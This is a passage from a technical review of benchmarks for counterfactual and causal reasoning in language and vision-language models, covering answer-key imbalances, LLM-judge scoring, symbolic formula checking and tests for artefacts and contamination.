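- At level 1, two actions follow each other but neither causes the other. Someone making coffee would still add hot water if she had not poured the milk, so the answer is "yes".
- Level 2 has a chain of causes. Opening a drawer lets someone take out a bowl and put a cucumber in it. Without the first step the last would not happen, so the answer is "no".
- At level 3, the supposition removes an action that never took place. The activity would usually still succeed, so the answer is mostly "yes".

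The level therefore largely determines the answer. Levels 1 and 3 make up 73% of the questions, so always answering "yes" could score up to 73% if only the yes or no counts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.5%, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters scored 60.1%, and the same Qwen model scored 72.6% after extra training on counterfactual questions. GPT-4o scored 6.2% overall and less than 10% on every level. A fixed preference for "yes" or "no" can't explain GPT-4o's scores, because either would do very well on at least one level. Missing answers or a marking rule that also covers the explanation are more likely causes.

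Chen and colleagues tried to separate perception from reasoning in two ways. First, they asked a smaller Qwen model whether the event in each supposition had happened. It answered 98.2% of these questions correctly, compared with 8.3% of the counterfactual ones. This is good evidence that the model could recognize the relevant events, provided that enough of them had not happened to make always answering "yes" a poor strategy. Second, they gave a larger model written annotations along with the video, and its accuracy rose only from 41.9% to 46.7%. Both results suggest that perception was not the main problem, though neither rules out that the main problem was how the answers were marked.

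*CausalVLBench* (Komanduri, Bhaila and Wu, 2025) avoids extracted graphs by using images of three simple systems whose causal relationships are known. The systems are a pendulum with a light and a shadow, a ball in a leaking glass of water, and a robot arm that operates coloured lights, and each has four variables. In the counterfactual task, the model gets the picture, the causal graph and a written list of the current values, and must predict all four values after an intervention. The list makes the picture largely unnecessary, so the task mostly tests inference.

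Without worked examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 83.4% of the pendulum values right, but Komanduri and colleagues warn that copying the current values inflates such scores. In the pendulum system, the pendulum's angle and the light's position both affect the shadow's length and position. A model could enter the new value of the changed variable and copy the other three. It would get all four values right when the question changes the shadow's length or position, which affect nothing else, and at least two right when the question changes the pendulum or the light. If the four variables are changed equally often, this model scores at least 75% without predicting any effect. The useful score covers only the variables downstream of the change, and most models did notably worse on it.

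The graph-finding task has a similar weakness. The model answers twelve yes-or-no questions per system, one for each possible arrow, and the true graphs have four, three and five arrows. Answering "no" every time therefore scores 66.7%, 75.0% and 58.3%. DeepSeek-VL2 with 27 billion parameters got exactly these scores.

In a harder task, the model sees two pictures and has to name the variable that somebody changed. It must distinguish that change from its effects, such as a moved light from the shadow that moved with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash named the right variable in 39.4% of the pendulum items, and in 47.4% when given eight worked examples. Guessing among the four variables gives 25%.

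CausalVQA, which Aaron Foss and colleagues released in 2025, uses real videos. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes its five types of question (counterfactual, hypothetical, anticipation, planning and descriptive) and design choices meant to discourage shortcuts. Leading models did significantly worse than people, especially on anticipation and hypothetical questions. The human score shows how much of the test a careful viewer can answer, which the other three benchmarks don't establish.

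| Benchmark | Source of the pictures | Causal graph | Human score on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMC-CF | Real videos, mostly a few seconds long | Extracted by a model, labels unchecked | None |
| CounterVQA | Real videos, about three minutes on average | Built by a language model, sample checked | None |
| CausalVLBench | Images of three simple systems | Known in advance | None in the main results |
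| CausalVQA | Real videos | None described | Well above the models |

### Controls for perception and guessing

A designer can separate perception from inference by running each item in three further versions.

If a model answers a question correctly without the picture, the item may not need the picture. On yes-or-no questions, a model may get about half right by guessing, so it is better to pair each question with two pictures that require different answers. For example, "Would any cat still be visible if the TV was off?" works with one picture of a cat on the screen and another of a cat on the sofa. A model that isn't given the picture can't tell the two items apart, and if it gives the same answer to both, it gets exactly one right.

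Before asking a counterfactual question about a picture, such as one that supposes two more plates, the designer asks how many plates there are. This factual question is best asked in a separate conversation, so that it doesn't prompt the model to count more carefully. For video, the factual question should cover every event that the counterfactual answer depends on, and should also mention some events that don't happen in the video. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) includes perception as a separate category among its more than 3,000 questions, but a factual question about the same picture as the counterfactual is more informative, because it shows whether the model had the facts it needed for that item.

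Replacing the image with a written description shows how well the model reasons when it has the facts. The person who writes the description shouldn't see the counterfactual question, or the description may hint at the answer. Someone else should confirm that the description contains enough information, such as which cat is on the screen.

Two models with the same score on the ordinary items can look very different on these versions:

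| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual question with the image | 55% | 55% |
| Factual question with the image | 60% | 95% |
| Counterfactual question with a description | 92% | 58% |

Model A reasons well but often misperceives the picture, while Model B perceives it correctly but then makes reasoning errors. For both models, the product of the last two scores is about 55%, which is the overall score we would expect if a correct answer requires both steps and they fail independently. An overall score well above the product would suggest that the model sometimes gets the answer without one of the steps, for example by guessing from the wording. A score well below it would suggest that the model has trouble combining steps it can do separately.

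## Scoring the steps and the explanation

A final answer shows little about the steps behind it. For example, the student who studied 5 hours a week without a tutor and scored 78 would have scored 92 with a tutor, but a model that makes a mistake along the way may answer 86, 83 or 80. If the question is only whether she would have scored more than 80, models that computed 92, 86 and 83 all answer "yes" and get full credit, although the last two computed the wrong score.

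Scoring only the final answer can also be too harsh. A model that makes a mistake in the last addition gets the same zero as one that ignored the tutor, and a model that writes a correct formula in an unexpected form may also get zero. Open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, have no single correct answer to compare a response with.

### Testing one step at a time

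Yang and colleagues divide a counterfactual question into four tasks. For the tutoring example, they would look like this:

| Task | What the model receives | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the variables | The student's record | Tutoring, parental income, study time and exam score, each in the right role |
| Draw the graph | The record and the correct variables | The arrows between them |
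| Identify the intervention | All of the above, the correct graph, and the question "What if she had had a tutor?" | The new value of the exposure |
| Infer the outcome | All of the above and the correct intervention | The new study time and the new score |

A model that names the wrong mediator in the first task still receives the right one before it draws the graph, so the error doesn't carry over. This makes it easier to locate a weakness, but the four scores don't show how often a model would answer the whole question unaided. A model that got each task right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right about 66% of the time.

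These are some of GPT-5's F1 scores, as percentages. The first four columns of scores are for the factual case, and the last two are for the case after the intervention.

| Dataset | Exposure | Covariate | Mediator | Outcome | New mediator | New outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRASS (everyday events) | 92.3 | 91.1 | 87.4 | 91.7 | 92.1 | 88.0 |
| CLOMO (arguments) | 89.8 | 87.6 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 85.3 |
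| Arithmetic (number bases) | 88.2 | 86.5 | 82.1 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| CVQA-Count (photographs) | 74.7 | 72.3 | 69.6 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 72.0 |
| Open-Critic (faulty programs) | 71.7 | 69.4 | 66.3 | 70.6 | 75.3 | 69.4 |

On the graph-drawing task, models mostly scored above 90, about what a program would score by always drawing the same six kinds of arrow. They also usually recognised the intervention, which the question states outright.

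The dataset affects scores more than the role of the variable does. GPT-5's score for exposures is 21 points lower on Open-Critic than on CRASS, while the scores within any row of the table differ by less than 10 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to the difficulty of images, symbols and code. The annotations may also be partly responsible, because Open-Critic labels an explanation of a program as the "exposure", and a model could reasonably label something else.

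The reported spread of the scores also leaves it unclear how answers were marked. Yang and colleagues report an average F1 of 92.3 for GPT-5, with a standard deviation of 4.6. An item usually has one exposure, so if an answer either matches it or doesn't, the item's F1 is 100 or 0, and the standard deviation would be about 27. Either they measured the spread between repeated runs, or the scoring gave partial credit for answers that shared some words with the reference. If it gave partial credit, 92.3 doesn't mean that GPT-5 named the right exposure in 92% of the items.

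### Whether mediators are the hard part

In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues name implicit mediators as a main obstacle to counterfactual reasoning. A mediator is often missing from the text, so a model has to infer it. If the model fails to do so, they argue, it can't follow the effect through to the outcome.

Some of the results fit this explanation. In the factual case, GPT-5's lowest score is for the mediator on ten of the eleven datasets. Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score 14.5 points lower for the mediator than for the exposure on CRASS.

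But GPT-5 does better on the new mediator than on the factual one in all eleven datasets, by 8 points on average, and so do four of the other six models. This suggests that inferring a mediator is not the main difficulty, because a mediator in an imagined situation should be at least as hard to infer as a factual one. The new mediator is probably easier because the last task supplies the factual one. Once a model reads that the lock on the treasure chest released, it only has to say that the lock would have stayed shut. In the first task, the model has to guess which mediator the annotator had in mind, and a good guess such as "the lid lifts" may not match.

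Llama 4 Scout shows the opposite pattern, scoring 81.2 for factual mediators and 70.1 for new ones on CRASS. Three Qwen models, with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, also show this pattern. These models may have real trouble carrying a change forward to the mediator.

On every dataset, all seven main models score lower on the new outcome than on the new mediator. Either the models also make errors after the mediator, or the outcome is harder to match. A direct test, which the four tasks don't include, would supply the new mediator and ask only for the new outcome. In the tutoring example, researchers would tell the model that the student would have studied 9 hours and ask for her score. If the model answered 92 after failing without the hint, the mediator was the problem.

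On Open-Critic, o4-mini was not the only model that could rarely recover a mediator from three steps earlier. Yang and colleagues report the same for three others:

| Distance to the mediator | o4-mini | Qwen | Gemini | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.2% | 58.3% | 66.4% | 45.5% |
| Two steps | 63.5% | 39.6% | 26.1% | 47.2% |
| Three steps | 9.7% | 12.1% | 7.5% | 3.6% |

All four models score below 13% at three steps, including Llama 4 Scout, which did slightly better at two steps than at one. This is another reason to doubt that limited working memory explains the fall, because different models would more likely reach a memory limit at different lengths. A fault in the three-step items or their scoring would affect all the models at the same length.

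Attempts to improve the scores don't resolve the question either. For variables in the input, Yang and colleagues gave models the output of specialised tools, such as programs that find names in text or objects in pictures. For mediators and new outcomes, they prompted models to reason step by step, take a vote among five attempts, or compare several lines of reasoning. These prompts raised o4-mini's outcome scores by 2 to 5.5 points. When GPT-5 worked through the whole question, its outcome score rose by 1 to 2 points with the tools, 3 to 6 with the prompts, and 5 to 9 with both.

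Yang and colleagues take the larger gain from prompting as a sign that mediators matter most, but the prompts also asked for better reasoning about the outcome, which could explain the gain. The baseline is also a problem because it comes from the earlier experiment in which the models received the correct variables and graph. CLOMO, like the counting images, has an impossible gain from tools. Llama 4 Scout's exposure score on it was 87.1 and reportedly rose by 21.0. The new score would exceed 100 whether the gain is in points (108.1) or a percentage of the old score (105.4).

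Testing the steps separately takes very little work when an author has the equations. For the tutoring item, the author can ask for the new study time as well as the new score, and a computer can check both. With annotated graphs, separate testing is worthwhile only for roles on which two annotators usually agree.

### From an explanation to a graph

Open questions need a different approach because nobody can list the correct variables in advance. WhatIfBench, by Wang and colleagues, contains 220 such questions, with 113 on science and technology, 79 on history and society, and 28 that combine the two. More than half of the questions needed revision before they passed review. The model being tested writes a free-form explanation, and another language model, GPT-5.4, acts as the judge and marks it.

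GPT-5.4 first splits the answer into short claims and labels the relations between them. Some labels are causal, such as "cause" and "result", and others only describe how the text is organised, such as "contrast" and "background". Only the causal relations count as arrows for the score. GPT-5.4 then gives each arrow a "yes" if the text explicitly supports it and a "no" otherwise. The instructions require a "no" in doubtful cases and forbid filling gaps from general knowledge. The arrow score is the share of "yes" verdicts, or zero if the answer contains no arrows.

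The final score is the average of the arrow score and a rubric score. The rubric is a list of criteria written for the particular question. GPT-5.4 scores each criterion as a whole number from 1 to 10, and the rubric score is the total as a percentage of the maximum.

Suppose that a model answers the smartphone question like this: "Without smartphones, most people would go online only from a computer. Ride-hailing apps would therefore have failed. Taxi companies would have kept their customers. Bread would also have been cheaper, because nobody would have photographed their meals." GPT-5.4 might extract four arrows:

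| Arrow | Does the text state the link? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No smartphones → people go online only from a computer | Yes ("without") | 1 |
| Online only from a computer → ride-hailing fails | Yes ("therefore") | 1 |
| Ride-hailing fails → taxi companies keep their customers | No, the reader has to supply it | 0 |
| Nobody photographs meals → bread is cheaper | Yes ("because") | 1 |

The arrow score is 3/4, or 75%. If the rubric has five criteria and the answer gets 6, 4, 4, 2 and 2, the rubric score is 18/50, or 36%, and the final score is 55.5%.

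The arrow score measures whether the answer states a link, not whether the link is true, so the absurd claim about bread earns a point and the sensible one about taxis doesn't. Wang and colleagues say that the score is not a judgement of real-world causes. A model could also raise this answer's arrow score to 100% without reasoning any better, by adding "so" to the sentence about taxis or by deleting that sentence. The absurd claim can lower only the rubric score, which is half of the mark. With the lowest possible rubric score, 10%, this answer would still get 42.5% overall, about the same as four small models that Wang and colleagues tested, which averaged between 40.8% and 44.4%.

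A rubric can also score an answer on something the question doesn't ask for. One question is "What If Female US Combat Pilots in WWII?" The answer discusses pilot shortages, resistance in the military and the effect on women's rights after the war. It scores 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 out of 10 on the five criteria, or 50% overall. The 3 is because it doesn't explain what earlier change in American society could have made the policy possible. An intervention sets a variable regardless of how it came about, so this criterion belongs to a backtracking counterfactual, which supposes a different past. Without this criterion, the answer would score 22 out of 40, or 55%. The model isn't given the rubric, so it has no indication that its score depends on the history before the premise.

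### Results on WhatIfBench

| Model | Arrow score | Rubric score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

All six models had higher arrow scores on science and technology than on history and society. GPT-5.5 scored 72.8 and 57.4, though its rubric scores were almost equal (64.0 and 62.0). Wang and colleagues suggest that physical mechanisms are more stable and therefore easier to follow. Another possibility is that people explain physics with "because" and "therefore" but tell history as a sequence of events, which would lower history's arrow scores even if the reasoning were equally good.

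One of their experiments supports this second reading. They gave GPT-5.5 the CausalCoT prompt, which asks for explicit causal steps. Its arrow score rose from 57.4 to 68.3 on history and society and fell from 72.8 to 64.0 on science and technology, but barely changed overall. These shifts of 9 to 11 points from a different prompt are nearly as large as the 12 points between the best and worst models in the table, so small differences in the arrow score within one subject area mean little.

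Wang and colleagues also labelled the faults in answers that scored below 60. The most common was a causal gap, meaning an unsupported arrow or a missing intermediate step, which appeared in 49% to 70% of these answers, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 drifted from the premise in 14.5% of its low-scoring answers, compared with 30% to 39% for the other models. The labels partly repeat the scores, since they were assigned using the scores and the judge's comments.

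### A GPT model judging GPT answers

The judge and the top-scoring model are both GPT models, so the judge might favour answers that resemble its own. Wang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, and final scores changed by 0.63 points on average and 1.57 at most. GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 5.5 points to 6.2, though it should have shrunk if the judges favoured their own families.

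This is good evidence against favouritism within a model family. It doesn't rule out a preference that language models share, such as one for a certain kind of orderly essay, and testing for that requires a comparison with people. On the rubric, the rank correlation was 0.888 between two people who marked the same answers, and 0.726 between the automatic score and the people. For the arrow score, the figures were 0.910 and 0.846. The rubric is therefore less reliable than the arrow score for ranking answers, and most of GPT-5.5's lead comes from the rubric (8.5 points over Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 2.6 on arrows). Separate agreement figures for each model would show whether people put GPT-5.5 equally far ahead.

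Three people also checked the extracted graphs. They accepted at least 98.7% of the claims but only 88.7% to 92.3% of the arrows. A wrongly extracted arrow can lower the model's score for something it never wrote. GPT-5.5 loses about 34 points on the arrow score. If its causal arrows have the same extraction error rate and the judge rejects every faulty arrow, GPT-5.4's extraction errors account for between a quarter and a third of that loss.

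Length is another common source of bias, because judges often prefer long answers. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for longer answers than usual, its final score was 65.2, compared with 65.6 for shorter answers and 64.6 for normal ones. Answers that only paraphrased the question scored 6.0, close to the minimum of 5. A harder test would use fluent answers full of false claims, such as the one about bread, and check how far the rubric score falls.

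### Checking a formula against the graph

A program can grade a model's answer when the question comes with a graph and the answer is a formula. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such program, DoVerifier, which checks whether the model's formula can be converted into the reference formula using the rules of probability and causal inference.

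Suppose the question is how tutoring (X) affects scores (Y) among students with a given parental income (Z). The reference answer is P(Y | do(X), Z), the probability of a score when somebody assigns the tutors. A model writes P(Y | X, Z), the probability of that score among students who happen to have a tutor. The two formulas are equal in the tutoring graph, but a text comparison marks the model's answer as wrong because "do" is missing.

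The proof uses do-calculus, a set of three rules by Pearl. One removes an observation that makes no difference, another removes an intervention that makes no difference, and the third replaces an intervention with an observation. A program can check on the graph whether each rule applies. For the third rule, it deletes every arrow that leaves X (tutoring) and tests whether X and Y (scores) are unrelated once Z (parental income) is known. With those arrows gone, tutoring and scores are connected only through parental income. That connection disappears among students with the same parental income, so the replacement is valid.

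The condition fails if the model writes P(Y | X) and leaves out income. Richer parents may both hire tutors and help with homework, and the formula would then count the effect of that help as an effect of tutoring. DoVerifier would reject this formula.

The program starts from one formula, applies every rule whose condition holds, and repeats this with each result until it finds the other formula or runs out of steps. He and his colleagues tested it on CLadder with four small models, allowing up to 20 steps, and compared it with exact text matching and with GPT-4o as a judge. The table shows the share of answers that each method accepted.

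| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% |

Mistral gains 36 points over exact matching and overtakes the two models that had been well ahead of it. For most of the recovered answers, replacing an intervention with an observation was enough. The instruction-tuned Llama, which already wrote its formulas in the expected form, gains just 2 points.

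The GPT-4o column shows that a language model can misjudge formulas. For the instruction-tuned Llama, 88% of the answers matched the reference exactly, but GPT-4o accepted only 66%, so it must have rejected at least 22% of all answers even though they were identical to the reference. He and colleagues suspect that the graph in the prompt caused these errors. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better, but identical formulas can be recognised without a language model.

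Measures of text similarity do no better. BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's representations of their words, gave P(Y) a similarity of 0.91 to the correct answer, P(Y | X), even though P(Y) leaves out the exposure X.

DoVerifier also found every match in a test on more than 10,000 pairs of formulas that were equivalent by construction. This shows that the program finds proofs that exist, but not that it rejects wrong formulas. We have to rely for that on the mathematical argument that each of its proof steps is valid.

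The argument holds only if the graph is right, and DoVerifier can work with a graph that the model produced. If the model omits the arrow from income to tutoring, P(Y | X) equals P(Y | do(X)) in its graph, so its wrong formula passes. Scoring should always use the reference graph.

The larger limitation for counterfactual benchmarks is that DoVerifier's formulas describe observations and interventions in a population. They can't express P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. The program could check a formula for the average effect of tutoring, but not the claim that this student would have scored 92. The author has to compute her score from the equations.

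### Questions with several correct answers

A symbolic check is also useful when a question has several correct answers and the benchmark lists only one. Suppose parental income affects which neighbourhood a family lives in, the neighbourhood affects whether a student gets a tutor, and income also affects scores directly. To estimate the effect of tutoring, a researcher has to compare students with the same income, from the same neighbourhood, or both. All three answers are correct, but if the benchmark lists only "income", a text comparison marks "neighbourhood" as wrong.

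In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) built a checker called CALVER for questions with several correct answers. They had models answer each question eight times, then compared methods for picking one of the eight answers. On 126 questions from CLEAR, a benchmark about causal graphs, CALVER's picks were correct 42.1% of the time, compared with about 31% for picking the most frequent answer and about 27% for using a language model as the judge. Voting does badly because the correct answers split the vote. If four correct answers get 15% each and one wrong answer gets 40%, the wrong one wins even though correct answers got 60% of the votes.

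The comparison favours CALVER, since on these questions the same test is used both to pick the answers and to mark them. In a subset that Vaidya and colleagues examined more closely, 11 of the 21 correct answers that CALVER picked differed from the one listed in the benchmark. This result matters more for benchmark authors, because marking by the list alone would have rejected those 11 correct answers.

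A version of CALVER that checked only the format of an answer was correct 23.5% of the time, less often than voting. Requiring a model to put its graph, method and result in labelled fields therefore does not replace checking what those fields contain.

### What each method costs

A symbolic check takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Most of the work is in building the reference graph and getting models to write answers that a program can read. Benchmarks such as CLadder already provide both, so there is little reason not to check formulas symbolically there. The check won't separate the strongest models on CLadder, though, because they make few errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.33% on CLadder for a model trained to write out a graph and its reasoning before answering.

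If the graph is only described in text, a program can extract it and then solve the question exactly. Vaidya and colleagues compared this with checking each answer against the graph the model drew for that answer. When the text named each arrow, extracting one graph and solving it was correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for checking each answer. When the graph was hidden in a story with distracting details, the two methods were about equal (83.7% and 85.6%, respectively). Benchmark authors need neither method because they know the graph before they write the story.

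Scoring open explanations is much more expensive. An answer with 20 causal arrows takes 22 calls to the judge: one to extract the graph, one for each arrow and one for the rubric. At that rate, 220 questions take 4,840 calls per model, and somebody has to write 220 rubrics first. The expense makes sense only when the author wants to measure the explanation itself. An author on a small budget could keep the rubric, drop the arrow score, and use the savings to pay people to mark a sample of the answers, including some that are fluent and false.

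## Testing whether artefacts explain the scores

An artefact is a feature of the data or the scoring that raises or lowers a model's score for reasons other than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Authors can check for the common ones before they publish, and so can anyone else who has the items and access to a model. The seven tests below are ordered roughly from least to most work, starting with one that needs only the answer key and ending with ones that need new questions.

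| Test | What it detects | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Constant answers | An uneven answer key | One fixed answer per question type scores nearly as well as the model |
| 2. Part of the input | Choices or wording that give the answer away | A score clearly above chance without the question, context or picture |
| 3. Factual answer repeated | A model that ignores the changed premise | A much lower score on items whose answer changes |
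| 4. Renaming and rewording | Reliance on names or phrasing | More answers change than when the same prompt runs twice |
| 5. Newer documents | Memorised source texts | A new model loses more on newer documents than an older model does |
| 6. New variants | Memorised items | A drop on new items that are no harder |
| 7. Paired items | Guessing, and cues that both items share | Many pairs with exactly one right answer |

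### How large a difference has to be

All of these tests compare scores, and on a small benchmark two scores can differ by several points by chance. CRASS, the source of the treasure-chest question, has 274 items. If a model gets 88% of them right, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 274), or about 1.96 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, 3.8 points, so the model's accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be from 84% to 92%. A benchmark would need four times as many items to halve that margin.

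When two models answer the same items, the most informative items are those that only one model gets right. Suppose one model gets 241 of the 274 right and the other gets 230. If only one is right on 25 items, the split is 18 to 7, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If only one is right on 61 items, the split is 36 to 25, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 20% of the time. The gap is 11 items in both cases, but only in the first is it reasonable evidence that one model is better.

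### One answer for everything

The first test is to calculate what a program would score if it always gave the most common reference answer. This has to be done separately for each question type and wording, because answers that are evenly split overall may be uneven within a type or wording. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions about removing a cause, 90% of them with the answer "no", and 500 about adding one, 90% of them with the answer "yes". Always answering "yes" scores 50%, but answering "no" to the first kind and "yes" to the second scores 90%. The same calculation would have shown, before anyone ran a model, that the wording of CLadder's collider questions determines the answer.

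The author should also count how often each model gives each answer. These counts showed that some models gave the same answer to every question in most of CounterBench's question types, and that GPT-5.2 leaned towards "no" on the simpler questions in DMC-CF. Averaging the accuracy on "yes" items with the accuracy on "no" items helps, because a model that always gives the same answer then scores 50%, even if one answer is correct more often than the other.

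### Answering from part of the input

The best-known failure of the second test comes from image-and-caption benchmarks, which test whether a model can tell "a girl in white facing a man in black" from a caption with the two colours swapped. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the captions, without the images, to two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar. On 9 of 10 tasks, text-only models did better than the 17 image-and-text models tested. Simple word-swapping rules had generated the benchmarks' wrong captions, including "The grass is eating the horse."

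Hsieh and colleagues then built a replacement, using ChatGPT to write fluent, plausible wrong captions. People removed those that also fitted the picture, as a caption with "girl" may if the original mentions a child. Software then selected examples so that the wrong caption was more plausible or grammatical about as often as the right one, and by about as much. On the remaining 7,512 examples, the text-only models scored between 49% and 50%, and people scored between 97% and 100%.

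After the repair, training on wrong captions also appeared less effective. On old-style items with one word replaced, it had raised a model's accuracy from 77.1% to 94.5%, about the human level. On the new items of that type, it raised accuracy only from 84.8% to 88.3%. The text-only scores near 50% are weaker evidence than they seem, because the balancing step forces those two models to chance. A text-only model not used in the filtering would be a fairer check for other cues.

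A benchmark author can run each counterfactual item with only the answer choices, then with the question but not its context, and then without the picture. The prompt should require an answer, since artefacts may not show up if the model declines to guess. Both a strong language model and a simple trained classifier, like the random forest that scored 87% on CLadder, are worth trying. Random guessing rarely scores above about 53% on 1,000 two-option items, or about 30% on the 274 four-option items of CRASS.

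If a model that sees only the answer choices scores above chance, its score gives a rough estimate of how many items are faulty. Suppose it scores 55% on a four-option test. If it can identify the answer in a share *k* of the items and guesses the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.55, so *k* = 0.40 and about 40% of the items are faulty. The author should rewrite those items or report them separately.

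The full prompt can also contain the answer. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, criticise studies that state known links in the prompt, such as that a gene causes a disease, and then credit the model with discovering them. The plate-counting item has a similar problem when the prompt supplies "original plate count (1)".

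### Repeating the factual answer

For the third test, the author sorts the items by whether the changed premise changes the answer. Suppose that the answer stays the same in 40 of 100 yes-or-no items. Four models could then get these results:

| Behaviour | Right on the 40 unchanged items | Right on the 60 changed items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the premise and gives the factual answer | 40 | 0 | 40% |
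| Always reverses the factual answer | 0 | 60 | 60% |
| Ignores the premise in half of the items | 40 | 30 | 70% |
| Uses every premise, with errors in 30% of items | 28 | 42 | 70% |

The last two models have the same total score, but one gets 100% of the unchanged items and 50% of the changed ones, while the other gets 70% of each. The printed HumanEval-Exe item would belong with the unchanged items because its output is the same under both numbering rules.

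When questions have open answers, wrong answers also show whether the model used the premise. If a model gets 30 numerical questions wrong and gives the factual number in 27 of them, it almost certainly ignored the change. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for a related error by testing 18 recent models on 544 short questions that are easy for people, some of them altered versions of familiar puzzles. Another language model labelled the wrong answers, and by its labels, about 8% came from solving the familiar version or accepting a false premise.

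### New names and wordings

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, gave three models invented data about a drink and its effect on health. They kept the data the same and changed only the drink's name. They did this with data in which the drink was beneficial and again with data in which it was harmful:

| Name | Effect in the data | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
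|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini answered according to the name. Claude gave the same answer regardless of the name or the data, so it would pass a renaming test. Each model was right in two of the four cases. A renaming test therefore needs items whose correct answers differ, or a model can pass it by never changing its answer. This is one illustration with older models and doesn't show how often such errors occur.

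To test a whole benchmark, researchers can rename the variables or rephrase the questions and count how many individual answers change. Average scores can hide the effect, because ten answers that go from right to wrong cancel out ten that go from wrong to right. Researchers should also run the original prompts twice to see how many answers change without any rewording. If 12% of answers change after renaming and 9% change on a rerun, the new names account for only about three percentage points. They should also check that each rewording keeps the meaning, since a changed question may have a different correct answer.

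### Questions from newer documents

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier experiments showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised much or all of the Tübingen dataset, a collection of variable pairs with known causal directions. A high score on a dataset the model has memorised is weak evidence of reasoning.

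One response is to write questions from documents published after a model's training data ends. To build CausalProbe-2024, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, collected BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024 and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn them into multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, each with a short background passage. The training data of the four models they tested ended between September 2021 and August 2023. For comparison, they used COPA (text from before 2011), e-CARE (text from before 2020) and CausalNet, a recent set that ChatGPT generated.

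| Model | COPA | e-CARE | CausalNet | CausalProbe, easy | CausalProbe, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 61.6% | 56.5% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.7% | 77.8% | 85.7% | 71.5% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1% | 86.1% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 69.2% |

Chi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the newness of the articles and conclude that these models mostly recalled causal knowledge from training. The table doesn't support this very well. The easy and hard questions come from the same articles, yet every model scored five to seven points lower on the hard ones, so the way questions are written clearly affects scores. CausalNet is newer than e-CARE, but three of the four models scored higher on it. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote the CausalProbe questions and answers, and when later tested it gave different answers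 to about 27% of the easy questions and 33% of the hard ones. Some of the original answers may be wrong, or the short passages may leave out something in the full article.

Chi and colleagues' check for contamination is also hard to interpret. It looks at the least expected words in a text, on the theory that a model will assign them higher probability if the text was in its training data. For LLaMA 3, the average negative log-likelihood of the least expected tenth was 16.64 for COPA and 9.03 for the easy CausalProbe questions. A lower value means that the model assigned the words higher probability, which by the method's own logic suggests that the text is more familiar, yet Chi and colleagues read it as a sign that the text is newer. The difference may reflect the length and style of the texts, since COPA items are a few short sentences.

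A better design would use the same generator and instructions to produce questions from articles published before and after the new model's training ended, and would also test an older model that had seen neither set. Suppose the new model scores 90% on questions from the older articles and 78% on questions from the newer ones, while the older model scores 70% and 68%. The older model's two-point drop suggests the newer questions are slightly harder. If the extra difficulty affects both models equally, familiarity could explain about ten points of the new model's twelve-point drop.

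This kind of test also goes out of date, because models trained since 2024 may have seen both the articles and the published CausalProbe questions. Testing a current model therefore requires new articles. Those articles would describe new events, but the kinds of cause and effect would already appear in many earlier reports, as with a 2026 flood that closes a school.

### New versions of the same item

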